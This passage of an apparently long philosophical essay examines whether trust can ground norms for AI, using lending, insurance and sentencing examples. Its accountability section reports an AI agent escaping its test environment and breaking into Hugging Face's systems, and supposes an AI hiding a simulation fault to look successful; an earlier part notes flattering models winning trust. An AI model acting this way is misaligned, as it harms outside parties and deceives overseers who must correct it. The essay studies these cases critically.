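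The experiments measured what people intended to do after a short exchange, not whether they later lost friends. People sometimes want comfort rather than advice, and a model that comforts a person who has just lost her job may be serving her. Comfort is less likely to serve someone who asks whether he was wrong to lie to his sister and wants to stay on good terms with her.

On von Eschenbach's account, a person who trusts needs good reason to believe that the trustee acts on her behalf. Feeling that a model understands and supports her is evidently not a good reason. The flattering model gained more trust by serving people worse. Developers who train models on users' ratings will tend to reward flattery unless they take care not to, and a company that measured its success by its users' trust would not notice the problem.

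### Distrust of a system that works

If trust can be too high, distrust must sometimes be right. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue this with the example of a health insurer that uses software to estimate a customer's risk of various illnesses, then raises her premium or refuses to cover her based on the estimate. Independent agencies have certified that the software meets every requirement. The customer may still be justified in distrusting it, because the insurer makes more money if it overestimates her risk, because she can't see how it calculates her score, or because no machine should make such an important decision.

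Paaßen and colleagues think the insurer's incentive can justify her distrust even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. The incentive seems a good reason for her to want an audit, but not to keep believing her score is too high after an honest audit has found nothing wrong.

Her complaint doesn't depend on the software making an error, though. Suppose it correctly detects early signs of kidney disease, and the insurer uses the result to charge her more. A less accurate system would have been better for her. Other customers may pay less as a result, so the insurer isn't necessarily doing anything unjust. But it isn't acting on her behalf, and improving the software wouldn't change that. Her doctor could use the same software to start treatment early. For this reason, Paaßen and colleagues direct distrust at a particular use of a system in a particular setting, not at the system itself.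 The customer can sensibly trust the software to find kidney disease while distrusting what the insurer does with the result.

They describe healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance that is partly reasoned and partly felt, and that can include a mere sense that something is not right. To tell it from prejudice, they propose judging distrust by what it relies on, since all distrust involves trusting something else. A doctor who doubts a software diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience is trusting that experience, while a patient who refuses the same software because of a rumour online is trusting the rumour. Healthy distrust therefore resembles fitting trust in that both need good reasons. This test is harder to apply to hunches, because people often can't say what a hunch rests on. A hunch probably justifies asking questions, but not refusing treatment.

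Paaßen and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defines a risk as a possible harm that someone accepts by making a decision, and a danger as one that comes from outside. An insurer that adopts the software takes a risk, while its customers face a danger because they had no part in the decision. Luhmann links trust only to risk, so on his view it makes no sense to ask decision subjects to trust the AI. This seems too strong for a customer who can choose another insurer, but it fits a defendant assessed by COMPAS quite well. Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, similarly shifts attention from users to citizens and argues that accuracy, safety and lawfulness are not sufficient from the standpoint of citizens' interests.

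Distrust alone does little for the defendant, because COMPAS scores him whether or not he trusts it. Paaßen and colleagues accept that many people lack the knowledge to distrust AI for good reasons, and that others, such as people applying for welfare, may have to go along with a system they distrust. They conclude that individual distrust is often not enough and that institutions and regulators must also act.

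### Manufactured trust

Governments are especially tempted to pursue trust for its own sake because it makes their decisions look legitimate. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti complain that research on public attitudes is full of advice about which "levers" will increase trust in AI, often without considering whether the systems deserve it. In *Worthy of Trust?*, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) call the likely result "manufactured trust", meaning inflated trust that doesn't reflect the quality of the underlying system. They think some vigilance is crucial if governments are to use AI fairly and accountably. They developed the argument in a 2026 article, which Flanders and Nungsari describe as rejecting the unqualified aim of maximising trust in favour of "calibrated" trust, which depends on accountability, people's vulnerability and a system's demonstrated trustworthiness.

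In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues report that four in five people would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring for reliability or independent checks. A welfare agency could respond by having outsiders test its software every month, or by putting "independently checked" on its website after one cursory test. Most claimants couldn't tell the difference, so trust might rise by the same amount either way. One way to detect such manufactured trust would be to see whether it falls when the software gets worse. If the agency published that the software's error rate had doubled and trust didn't change, that trust would have little to do with the software.

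Even trust that is well calibrated overall can lead to errors. Dr Clark accepted 78 percent of the answers of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time, so his overall level of trust was almost perfectly calibrated. Yet he made the most errors of the three, because he lacked Brown's ability to tell which answers to doubt.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) recommends approaching generative AI with "hopeful skepticism" rather than trust, but this has the same difficulty. General scepticism would make Clark accept fewer answers, and that alone would make his results worse. It helps if it leads him to check the sources and find out which answers are wrong. Many people don't do this at work. In the Melbourne survey, 66 percent of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 42 percent did so at least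 sometimes.

### What distrust costs

But people can also trust too little. A doctor who rejected everything the AI told her in the 100 cases would make 50 errors, 30 more than Adams, who accepted everything. Busuioc and Maggetti agree that unconditional distrust of AI can make public services less effective and less legitimate.

There is good evidence that people sometimes reject useful systems. Flanders and Nungsari cite 2015 experiments in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans on average. They also cite 2019 work by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who linked patients' resistance to medical AI with their belief that it ignores what is unique about them. A patient who refuses a good cancer test for this reason may die of a tumour the test would have found.

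Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that healthy distrust delays the use of AI, and that an institution can't wait for everyone to get over their misgivings. They reply that the delay is often worth it, given AI's record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance, and because new proposals based on hype keep appearing. People need time to learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it.

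This reply is much stronger for some uses than for others. Few customers will be badly hurt if an insurer has to wait a year before pricing policies with its new software. But if a hospital waits a year to adopt software that finds tumours its radiologists miss, some patients will die because of the delay. Whether a system works for or against the people it assesses is therefore relevant to how long they should delay its use, as well as to whether they should trust it.

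Public distrust can also be a reasonable response to experience. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI in one review, and that earlier failures of automated decisions had sometimes contributed to people's concerns. In such cases, a government that wants people to use its systems has to deal with the failures, but better systems may still not be enough. Hyde's *Review of the European Commission Joint Research Centre report*, which is about public communication, not AI, argues that being trustworthy doesn't reliably produce trust and can sometimes reduce it. A hospital that publishes its software's mistakes might lose patients to one that doesn't disclose its own.

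Trying to win people's trust in a good medical tool is fine as long as the method would fail for a bad one. Suppose a patient with kidney disease refuses her doctor's software because she fears that her insurer will see the result. An advertisement about the benefits of AI might change her mind, but it would work equally well if the insurer were going to see everything. A law that barred the insurer from using the result would give her a good reason to accept the software.

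## Whether trust can ground the norms for AI

A law that stopped an insurer from using a patient's test results might make her more willing to trust her doctor's software. But the insurer would probably owe her that protection even if she trusted nobody. This is a problem for the strongest of the three readings of "foundation", on which the rules for AI get their authority from trust. Von Eschenbach comes close to this reading but doesn't defend it, so the objection may not refute his own argument.

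A refused loan is a good test of the idea. Von Eschenbach mentions software that lenders use as an alternative to credit agencies' scores. When its designers lack precise data about applicants, they may use a proxy such as a zip code. Citing Onora O'Neill's 2020 article *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age*, he says that such proxies discriminate against minority communities. Because companies often keep the software confidential, the people it harms can rarely dispute the result or get a remedy.

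Suppose a baker asks the only bank in town for a loan to replace her oven. She has repaid every debt, but the bank's software predicts that she will default, mainly because many borrowers in her district have. The bank turns her down without saying why. If the norms for AI get their authority from trust, the bank owes her a fair assessment only because she trusts it.

### Values that trust borrows

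The dependence objection holds that trust gets its moral force from other values:

1. If trust gives a rule its authority, people must be able to say what trust demands without already assuming the value that the rule protects.
2. On von Eschenbach's account, what trust demands depends on the trustor's interests, on justice, on the law and on her deep commitments.
3. Therefore, rules that protect these things do not get their authority from trust.

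The second premise restates von Eschenbach's own conditions, and the broker who bought coal shares fails the last of them.

One of Baier's examples also supports the premise. A man who has promised to help a friend move house arrives and says he has left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself, because he couldn't break his promise. Baier would accept no more promises from him. He kept his word, but a trustworthy person knows when a promise matters less than something else. To work out what trust required of him, one has to know how much caring for a sick mother matters compared with helping a friend move.

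The first premise is convincing in the case of justice. If the bank had to be fair only because the baker trusted it, and her trust were fitting only if the bank were fair, neither fact would explain the other.

The first premise is too strong for some other duties. A promise to feed a neighbour's cat matters because the cat needs food, yet the promise creates a new duty. Trust can also create one. Suppose the bank's manager tells the baker to leave everything with him, and she stops looking for other lenders. He now owes her a prompt answer, largely because she is counting on him. If she had distrusted him and kept looking, a late reply would have wronged her much less.

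One can therefore test whether a duty depends on trust by imagining the same case without the trust. The manager would then have little duty to hurry, but the bank would have the same duty not to judge the baker by her race. Baier makes a similar point about contracts. If a plumber plants explosives in someone's basement, the wrong he commits is not breach of contract. It isn't mainly a breach of trust either, because it would be just as bad if the householder had distrusted him from the start.

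The objection does not affect people who use "trust" only as a label, because a label can take its content from other values.

### Trust among accomplices

According to the neutrality objection, trust is as useful to bad people as to good ones:

1. If trust were enough to give rules moral authority, the rules of any group whose members trusted each other would have some.
2. The members of a criminal gang can trust each other.
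3. The gang's rule against talking to the police has no moral authority.
4. Therefore, trust is not enough to give rules moral authority.

Forst (2022), in *The Justification of Trust in Conflict*, supplies the theory behind this objection, although his subject is politics, not AI. He calls trust "normatively dependent", meaning that it is not itself a value and needs support from other norms to count as good. On his account, trust is internally justified when the trustor has reasons that satisfy her and the trustee acts as she hoped. It is fully justified only when those reasons would also stand up to general public scrutiny. Trust among gang members can be internally justified without being fully justified. So can citizens' trust in a government because it is waging a war of aggression that they support.

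Suppose two lenders secretly agree never to undercut each other's interest rates. Both have kept the agreement for ten years, so each has excellent reason to trust the other. Borrowers don't have to respect the arrangement just because the lenders trust each other.

Someone might doubt the third premise, because a burglar who informs on his partner purely for the reward has arguably done him some wrong. But Baier thinks breaking trust would be wrong in general, other things being equal, only if most familiar kinds of trust relationship were morally sound, and she doubts that they are. She writes that women, workers and former slaves have had good reason for watchful distrust and sometimes for "judicious untrustworthiness". Even if the burglar did wrong his partner slightly, the foundation thesis is that trust explains rules people ought to follow on the whole, and nobody thinks the burglars'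 code of silence is one of these.

Von Eschenbach can easily avoid the neutrality objection because his conditions include justice and the law. But then justice separates good trust from bad, as the dependence objection claimed. A defender of the strongest reading therefore faces a dilemma. If trust includes a requirement of justice, it presupposes the value it was meant to support. Otherwise, it also supports gangs and price-fixing lenders.

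### People who trusted nobody

The scope objection concerns the people whom the rules protect:

1. Trust gives a trustee duties only to the person who trusts.
2. Many rules for AI protect people who have not trusted anyone.
3. Therefore, those rules do not get their authority from trust.

The baker went to the bank because there was no other, and she deserves a fair assessment even if she thinks the bank is dishonest. A defendant scored by COMPAS has even less choice. These rules also protect some people who never deal with the trustee. For example, if a client cares nothing about the climate, her broker can fulfil her trust completely by buying her profitable shares in a coal plant, even though a family downwind breathes the plant's smoke.

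Von Eschenbach's best answer is to treat the public as the trustor, as he does with COMPAS, since the defendant is a member of the public. This helps explain why a court owes something to everyone, not just to the people who admire it. But most of the public might trust a court that treats a minority badly, and their trust would then be a poor guide to what the court owes that minority. Judges would also still have to be impartial if the public lost faith in the courts altogether, and people with good reason for distrust are often the ones who most need the rules.

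### Whether trust could survive disclosure

Baier proposed a test for telling when trust is corrupt. A trust relationship is morally decent if it could survive each party's learning what the other relies on to keep it going. Her example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband trusts his wife with the care of their children. If he relies on her love for the children, telling her so is likely to strengthen the trust. If he relies on her fear that he would cut off her money, learning this would give her a reason to look for a way out of the relationship. He would have a similar reason if he learned that she relies on his never noticing what she does behind his back.

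Baier's test can find faults that an accuracy check would miss. Suppose the bank lends to the baker's neighbour at 14 percent. Its software set this rate because customers like him rarely compare offers, and that prediction is accurate in his case. He trusts the bank, which has kept every promise it made. If he learned that the bank was relying on him not to compare offers, he would start doing so, so his trust in the bank fails the test.

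Baier's test partly answers the neutrality objection, because it separates some corrupt trust from decent trust without first listing the values that decent people hold. It doesn't exclude the trust between the two price-fixing lenders, who each know that they rely on each other's greed. Baier doesn't claim that hers is the only test, and she grants that "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass it if people lack the normal pride that makes them resent being used. She also allows exceptions, such as people's trust in their fellow citizens not to commit crimes, which has to rest partly on fear of punishment.

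The scope objection remains unanswered, and Baier came close to admitting this. She worried that her test covers only relationships between two parties and leaves out the network around them. Borrowers have no say in whether the lenders' trust is decent. Forst objects that she doesn't distinguish reasons the two parties could share from reasons a wider public could accept. He takes the wider requirement from the political theorist Mark Warren, who holds that a trust relationship is legitimate to the extent that one could justify it to everyone it affects. The lenders' agreement fails Warren's test because no borrower would accept it.

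Warren's test deals with both accomplices and third parties, but it does so by treating everyone affected as entitled to a justification. That entitlement is part of what makes it a good test of trust, yet borrowers have it even if they have never trusted either lender.

### Trust as respect

Cohen thinks trust is worth having apart from its benefits because it shows a kind of respect. On his account, to trust someone is to rely on her commitment, which treats her as a moral agent, someone who can act on a commitment. People therefore have a moral reason to trust, but a limited one, since nobody has to trust a liar or leave a car with someone who can't repair it.

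If Cohen is right, Forst is wrong to say that trust is never itself a value, but this is of limited help against the neutrality objection. A burglar who relies on his partner's word also treats him as a moral agent, so there would be something good even in their trust. That is a little odd but not absurd, because one can admire the loyalty of thieves and still want the police to catch them. However, the good in their trust would not give their code of silence any authority.

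Cohen also describes how trust creates obligations. One person invites another to take on an obligation, and once the other accepts, she owes the first person the action. This fits the case of the bank manager who told the baker to leave everything with him. Cohen's account explains how trust can add a duty of its own, which is a good reply to the claim that the dependence objection shows trust adds nothing. But it makes the problem of scope harder, because the defendant issued no invitation to COMPAS or to the company that sold it. Cohen allows that a role can carry commitments, as a doctor's does. A bank might likewise commit itself to treating every applicant fairly when it takes a banking licence. The licence would then explain why the bank owes the baker fairness, and the bank would owe her this before she decided whether to trust it.

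The baker is also asking the bank to trust her with $12,000. Cohen agrees with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz that people should avoid distrusting others for the wrong kinds of reasons. D'Cruz takes an example from Barack Obama's memoir. When Obama was young, an older woman in his grandparents' building complained to the manager that he was following her, and she refused to apologise when she learned that he lived there. Cohen thinks such distrust shuts people out of the moral community, by which he means those willing to rely on one another's commitments. The baker could fairly say that the bank has done something similar to her, because she has kept every promise to repay and the bank has given more weight to what her neighbours did.

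The most interesting thing trust explains about the refused loan may be why the applicant might feel insulted as well as disappointed, even if another lender gave her the money the next day. But telling good reasons for distrust from bad ones requires a judgement about fairness. Her own unpaid debts would have been a good reason to distrust her, while her neighbours' debts seem to be a bad one, at least when her own record is so good.

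### Expectations that a community shares

Von Eschenbach widens the scope of trust by treating it as a public virtue. On this view, the bank has to meet the community's expectations of banks, whatever the baker thinks of it. The idea also helps answer the neutrality objection, since a gang violates the expectations of the community around it.

But communities can expect the wrong things. Suppose most people in a town think that banks should lend to local families first and to immigrants only if money is left over. A bank that does this meets the town's expectations. A critic has to say that the immigrants' expectations were the right ones, and she can't show this by counting how many people share them. She will probably appeal to equality, as von Eschenbach does when he discusses the courts, and this raises the dependence objection again.

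Amugongo and his co-authors draw a different conclusion from the idea that trust is social. They describe trust as a moral relationship that carries duties of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. In their view, a person who uses an AI system also has an indirect relationship with its developers, the organisations that deploy it and lawmakers. In Ubuntu, the African philosophy behind their account, people become persons through their relationships with others. Amugongo and his co-authors ask for collective as well as individual consent, so that communities can vet a system before anyone uses it on them.

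One of their examples is software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would meet at the start to agree on what counts as success, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. They would help choose the data, and developers would explain their design choices. A bank could hold similar meetings in the baker's district. Residents might well say they would accept somewhat higher interest rates for everyone if the bank stopped using postcodes.

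Of the four replies, this one comes closest to answering the scope objection, because it brings in people who never chose to deal with the bank. But suppose the baker thinks the meetings are a sham and stays at home. The bank still owes her honesty and respect, and Amugongo and his co-authors would surely agree, since they regard mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice. The duties then come from the bank's power over her rather than from her trust. The authors also treat integrity as prior to trust when they write that "trust is a by-product of integrity".

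A defender might ground the norms in trustworthiness instead of trust. Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024), in *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, reject the view that trust matters mainly because it speeds up the adoption of AI. They treat trustworthiness as a requirement that any AI innovation must meet to be desirable. A bank can be trustworthy even when nobody trusts it, so this approach avoids much of the scope objection. It doesn't avoid the dependence objection, because explaining why a bank deserves trust requires appealing to things like honesty, competence and fairness.

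### Communicated reliability

If trust can't support most of the rules, something else might. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that nobody needs morally trustworthy AI and that it is enough to communicate how reliable a system is. Recent experiments suggest that people judge better how far to rely on AI when they see its reliability scores. One such score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it catches):

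F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the bank tests its software on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. The software flags 100 people as likely to default, and 80 of them did. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so F1 is also 0.8. A loan officer who knows this can judge how much weight to give a warning much better than one who knows only that the software is "trustworthy".

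However, the average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the 100 people flagged live in the baker's district, and 18 of them repaid their loans. Of the other 60, only 2 repaid.

| | Flagged | Defaulted | Repaid | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's district | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| Elsewhere | 60 | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| All borrowers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

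A warning about someone in the baker's district is little better than a coin toss. Dorsch and Deroy could rightly reply that the bank should report the score for each district. This would show that the evidence for refusing her was weak, which trust doesn't explain. But someone still has to decide that districts matter and that, say, birthdays don't, and a reliability score doesn't determine that choice.

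The reliability of the bank's predictions is also hard to measure, because the bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. It could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject to estimate how many would repay. But even high reliability wouldn't justify every refusal. If the bank had secretly bought the baker's medical records and correctly predicted that she would soon be too ill to work, it would still have wronged her.

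### Accountability

Someone who is accountable has to answer for what she does and may suffer for doing it badly. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this accountability is missing when institutions hand work to AI. A scientist who hides a fault in a simulation to make it look successful knows beforehand that she is risking her career, but an AI system that does the same has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

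DeBardeleben gives a real case from July 2026, in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks it is wrong to say the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing its assigned goal. People had told it to attempt advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse and had relied on containment that failed. An account of the incident should therefore examine their decisions.

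The same reasoning applies to the bank, which could dismiss a loan officer who threw away every application from the baker's district. Software that did the same could not be penalized this way, so some person has to answer for the result. This is why the baker needs someone to complain to and a way to have the decision changed, which von Eschenbach found missing from lending software. She needs both whether or not she trusted the bank. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor. A bank could follow this advice by having an employee review each refusal the software recommends and a separate team look for patterns among the refusals.

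Accountability can serve any standard. A manager can hold loan officers to account by dismissing them for lending too much in poor districts. Someone has to decide what the officers should answer for and to whom, so accountability depends on other values about as much as trust does. Its advantage over trust is that it doesn't depend on the attitude of the person it protects.

### Rights

Forst's basic right to justification could supply the standard. He thinks everyone has this right, which lets them question others' reasons for acting towards them or expecting things of them. Trust is fully justified only between people who respect the right, so for him trust depends on it. Friends and business partners may expect more of each other than the right requires, but they must meet at least that requirement for their trust to be justified.

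This explains why the bank owes the baker reasons even if she despises the bank, and why it can't excuse itself by citing the software's average accuracy and happy shareholders. She is entitled to reasons that hold for her too. The law sometimes recognizes such an entitlement, as when the EU AI Act provides a right to an explanation for certain uses of AI, including credit.

A right to reasons doesn't settle which reasons are good enough. The bank might say that using postcodes keeps interest rates down for everybody else, and the baker might answer that she is paying for her neighbours' defaults. Forst's right gives her the standing to have this argument with the bank, but she could still lose it, and nobody thinks she has a right to the loan itself.

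Rights also leave out something that trust captures. Suppose the manager has known the baker for twenty years and assures her that he will read her application himself. He never opens it. A colleague assesses it fairly, refuses it for good reasons and explains them clearly. Her rights as an applicant are intact, and she would have been refused even if the manager had kept his word, but she can still say that he betrayed her.

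### Trusting the auditors

A defender of trust can also argue that every replacement for it needs people to carry it out. Someone has to calculate the reliability scores honestly, an auditor has to look into the refusals, and a judge has to enforce the baker's rights. The baker can't check all of them herself, and if she hires someone to do it, she can't check everything he does either, so at some point she has to trust somebody. Reliability, accountability and rights therefore all seem to depend on trust.

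Much of this is correct. Some of what people call trust in auditors may only be reliance, because an auditor who expects others to check her work has a selfish reason to be careful. Forst accepts that a background threat of legal sanctions can give people the security to trust one another, but he adds that when fear of sanctions becomes the main motive, trust has turned into control. But no bank or court could run on control alone, since the people who impose the sanctions would need someone to control them.

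Independent checks reduce the need for trust but don't eliminate it. If the baker can take her case to an ombudsman, then to a court, and then to a newspaper, she doesn't have to trust any one of them very much, as long as they aren't all likely to fail together. Warren describes democracies as working partly this way. They allow for distrust, and citizens who distrust each other's parties can still trust the institutions through which they argue and vote.

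The argument shows that rules can't work without trust, but not that they get their authority from it. A court can't work without language either, but language isn't why a judge must be impartial. A stronger objection comes from Baier, who thinks that morality needs trust to thrive but that immorality thrives on some forms of trust too. If rules got their authority from trust simply because they need it, the price-fixing lenders' agreement would also have authority, since it would collapse without trust.

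Trust in auditors also needs reasons. Herzog and colleagues say that the most vulnerable person in a chain of trust, such as a patient, must at least be able to judge whether the intermediary deserves her trust. The baker must be able to judge an auditor in the same way. She would want to know whether the bank pays him, whether he has ever published a finding the bank disliked, and whether he looked at refusals in her district. These questions are about independence, honesty and fairness, so trust in the auditor depends on the same values as trust in the bank.

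Even if trust is only a necessary condition, it makes a large practical difference. Suppose the law forbids lenders to use postcodes, but the ombudsman who hears complaints used to run the bank, as everyone in town knows. The bank would still be wrong to refuse a baker a loan because of where she lives, but without trust in the ombudsman, she would have little reason to spend three weeks on a complaint.
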